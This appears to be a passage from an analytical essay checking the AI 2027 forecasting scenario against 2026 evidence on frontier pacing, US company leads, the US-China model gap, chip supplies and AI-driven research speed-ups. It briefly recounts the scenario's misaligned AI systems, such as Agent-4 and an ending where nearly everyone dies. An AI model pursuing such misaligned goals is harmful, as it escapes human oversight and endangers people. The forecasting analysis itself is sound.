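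Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time by acting together without giving up America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

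In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no safety incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

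Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Pretraining is the first and largest-scale stage of building a model, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei compares six weeks with the gap between companies, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous systems arrive. But if Lifland is right, the delay probably shortened Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks. OpenBrain's slowdown was far more drastic, since it gave up its best research system and accepted a multiplier of 20 instead of 70.

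Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the policy continues throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, which is more than he expects from the pretraining delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't an independent check on Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the policy to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

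Lifland also wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the US to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. American leaders would then have to judge how much of their lead they could give up, as the Oversight Committee does in October 2027.

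## Does the assumed lead match what is known of real AI developers?

The single clear leader has proved to be the scenario's least accurate assumption about real companies. The six-month gap with China has proved much more accurate, though partly for reasons the scenario doesn't give.

### One clear leader

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to lumping several very different companies into OpenBrain. Harms argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, so it is "very wrong" to imagine a front-runner three or more months ahead of its competitors. Harms expects them to stay close because researchers take what they know to new employers, people talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

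In a reply, a commenter who is apparently one of the scenario's authors conceded much of this. The team treats the companies separately in its wargames, and over the previous six months the author had come to think the race was closer than it had seemed. But the author still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, reasoning that OpenAI had faltered and that regression to the mean could again give one company a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

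That argument works only if a lead of a couple of months is normal. The main evidence for this comes from one period, when OpenAI had a head start in compute. A couple of months is also less than the scenario's 3 to 9 months, though it fits the AI Futures Project's own later grading, which put the real lead at 0 to 2 months.

Public test results from 2026 show a close race with a changing leader. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines about ten tests into an Intelligence Index. When version 4.0 of the index came out, the technology news site The Decoder reported scores of 50 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 48 for Google. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took a lead of nearly five points. Anthropic's successor model, Fable 5.1, scored 66 on 1 September, against 61 for the best models from OpenAI and xAI.

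A five-point lead can be roughly converted into months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Going by that date, Anthropic was almost three months ahead, which is at the bottom of the scenario's range, although Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. But OpenAI's model, which scored 61, was out by mid-July, so OpenAI had come within a point of Fable 5 in about five weeks.

Only days later, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 33.2% to 26.2% on a test of reasoning about professional documents. By November, OpenAI had the second-best model on the overall index. The measured lead in 2026 could be a few weeks or three months, depending on the date and the task. None of these tests directly measures how much a company's internal models speed up its research, which is what matters most in the scenario.

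### Does the story flatter OpenAI?

One critic reads AI 2027 as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. OpenAI's competitors hardly figure in the story, and in one ending the government lets OpenBrain absorb their staff and hardware. Chinese AI is always misaligned while American AI might not be, which the critic argues makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. The critic also sees the emphasis on compute as an OpenAI habit, arguing that if compute were always decisive, DeepSeek wouldn't be prominent and Meta's Llama 4 would have been excellent.

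A published response argues that the scenario would work just as well if OpenBrain were another company, or if Moonshot led the Chinese project. Even with no American competitors, DeepCent would probably still automate its research and build something like Agent-4. On this view, the important question is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, whoever builds it.

The response is right that OpenBrain wins the race ending and nearly everyone dies. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's AI is misaligned largely because competitive pressure keeps DeepCent from stopping to rebuild it. A US company in second place would be under the same pressure, but Kokotajlo and colleagues never show that case, so readers see only a cautious America and a reckless follower.

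Some readers may well have taken away the lesson the critic fears. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read the scenario. When asked whether the US could pause if AI were getting out of control, he said he didn't know and worried that China would carry on. The critic counts this as a failure for AI 2027, but another commenter counts it as a success, since American officials were worried about China long before the scenario came out and Vance at least treated a pause as conceivable.

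### Is China six months behind?

Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The data run to December 2025.

The index can be used to check the comparison behind AI 2027's six-month lead. DeepSeek's R1 scores about 139 and OpenAI's o1 about 143, so R1 was probably slightly worse, although the error ranges just overlap. The best public models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about three months of progress. Adding the six and a half weeks between the two releases gives a lead of a little over four months, not counting how long each company held its model back. This makes six months look more reasonable than the release dates alone did.

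The gap also changes a lot over time. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from four months earlier. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released further models by the start of December, but those also scored about 145, while Google had reached 154 with Gemini 3 Pro.

For 2026, the most careful estimates come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) treats AI models like students sitting an exam. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using the formula:

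chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the US model whose ability was closest to the Chinese model's and counts the months between their releases. It used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and again in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done similar work on hacking ability. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, uses the Artificial Analysis index to estimate less formally that the gap is under two months.

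| Chinese model | Tests | Closest US model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI's | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | Opus 4.6 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests, CAISI and UK AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

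The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because they come from different tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably the better guide. CAISI is part of a government that has an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

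The gap seems to have narrowed. UK AISI now estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so both figures roughly indicate how far behind China is, though neither measures it exactly.

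Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Government tests covered only hacking, but there K3 clearly trailed the best US models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best US models managed to run arbitrary code on about 20 of them, and K3 did so on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best US models completed 28.5.

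Some reports give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. We can't compare this with the scenario's six-month lead without knowing how fast scores were rising.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they probably understate the lead. The forum post points out that Anthropic had Mythos internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. That difference alone could turn a gap of under two months into one of about six. CAISI's PortBench results show how much difference an unreleased model can make. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, scored 80%.

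This is the same correction that Kokotajlo and colleagues made for R1 and o1, but with better evidence about how long the American company held its model. Six months remains a sensible estimate of the internal gap for 2026, though the gap might grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

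### Is China short of chips?

Some readers complained that Dean's compute forecast ignores China when discussing chip production. They pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's AI chips into one system and can in principle rival Nvidia's equipment. Huawei announced the system a week after AI 2027 came out.

A reply from the scenario's side points out that the forecast does count Chinese production, along with smuggled and legally imported chips. It also argues that CloudMatrix changes little, because it is about half as cost-efficient as the systems US companies can buy, and US companies are investing four to five times as much. Together, those figures would give US companies eight to ten times as much new compute. Huawei had also imported the main parts for the chips in CloudMatrix, so the announcement wasn't evidence that China could make them in large numbers.

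If anything, Dean seems to have expected too many Chinese chips. A newer forecast has China acquiring the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is worth roughly two and a half H100s, so the central estimate is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. AI 2027 has China adding 1.5 million in the year to mid-2026, which is at the top of that range. In the newer forecast, about 60% of the chips are legally imported from Nvidia and 25% are Huawei's, while in the scenario more than half are Huawei's and a sixth are legal imports. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is limiting Huawei's production.

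The world is adding chips much faster than China is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and forecasts that the stock will grow two- to threefold in 2026. On those numbers, China would be getting only 2–4% of the new chips, far below its 12% share of world compute in the scenario. This excludes chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. ByteDance alone was expecting to use a cluster in Southeast Asia with perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents.

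China's compute is also spread across many companies, whereas in AI 2027 the government pools it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies competing as fiercely with one another as with foreign companies. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

Chinese developers have stayed roughly six months behind with less compute than the scenario gives them, and without pooling it. Distillation of American models probably explains some of this, and published research helps too. But the small gap still supports the critic who thought AI 2027 put too much weight on chips, at least for the period before AI does most of the research.

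### Who has the chips in America?

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other things.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world's working AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 10–15% |
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 million | up to about 12% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6–8% |
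| Meta's AI lab | perhaps 1 million | about 5% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4–5% |

Dean's forecast of the leading company's share of compute looks good. He expected it to average 14% of the world's total around mid-2026. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both continued, OpenAI's share would rise by about 60% by August 2027, to between 16% and 24%, a range that includes OpenBrain's 20% at that point in the scenario.

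The company with the most chips didn't have the best model. In both 2024 and 2025 Anthropic spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, yet by June 2026 it was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic has since been catching up in compute. It agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 datacentre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so some of the consolidation that takes a presidential order in AI 2027 is happening through commercial deals.

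Epoch AI expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their shares of the world's compute. If they together have 20% and keep growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. AI 2027 predicts this concentration of compute, but with one company at the top instead of two.

### Does automation favour the leader?

In AI 2027, a small lead becomes a large one because the company with the best AI also does the fastest research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

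METR's comparison of Anthropic's overall progress in two periods doesn't show that the company has a progress multiplier of 2. The multiplier covers only AI's help with algorithms, but Anthropic also had more chips in the second period, and it was already using AI in the first.

A rough conversion is still possible. *Takeoff Forecast* treats algorithms as about half of all progress. If the other half carried on at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

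0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

METR attributes most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI. If "most" means more than half, the multiplier is between 2 and 3, relative to the earlier period. OpenBrain has a multiplier of 2 in December 2026, so the scenario may be close to right about the pace. This estimate leans high, though, because well-specified tasks are the easiest to train on and research ability may be improving more slowly.

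The figures for OpenAI are even harder to convert. In November 2026 the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. But METR's calculation doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of bigger training runs and better data, which also lower the loss. The models' usefulness also hasn't necessarily grown seven times faster.

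Two companies seem to be accelerating at once, which matters for OpenBrain's lead. Suppose their multipliers followed Dean's forecast, in which OpenBrain's rises from 1.3 to 2 during 2026. A rival two months behind on the same path would have a multiplier of about 1.9 at the end of the year. At that rate the leader would gain only about a month and a half of unaided progress in a year, and one good model from the rival could erase that gain.

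By August 2027 the same two-month lead would matter far more. OpenBrain's multiplier is then 25, and a rival two months behind would have one of about 10, so OpenBrain would pull ahead by another 15 months of unaided progress every month. The close race of 2026 is therefore not strong evidence against one developer pulling far ahead in 2027, though it makes it much harder to guess which one.

Harms's reasons for expecting companies to stay close would also weaken as research sped up. When a researcher takes two months to change jobs, their knowledge is still fairly fresh at today's pace, but at a multiplier of 25 it would be behind by the equivalent of years of research. Quick leaks would matter more, and Anthropic seems worried about them. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

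The AI Futures Project's later work also allows rivals more time. *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 without a government delay, which would give OpenBrain's US rivals about three more years to overtake OpenBrain before automation made a lead so valuable. The later date would also help China. According to the reply that defended Dean's forecast, China has a very serious chance of overtaking the US in both compute and AI after 2030, because by then China might be able to make advanced chipmaking machines and the US might be running short of power.
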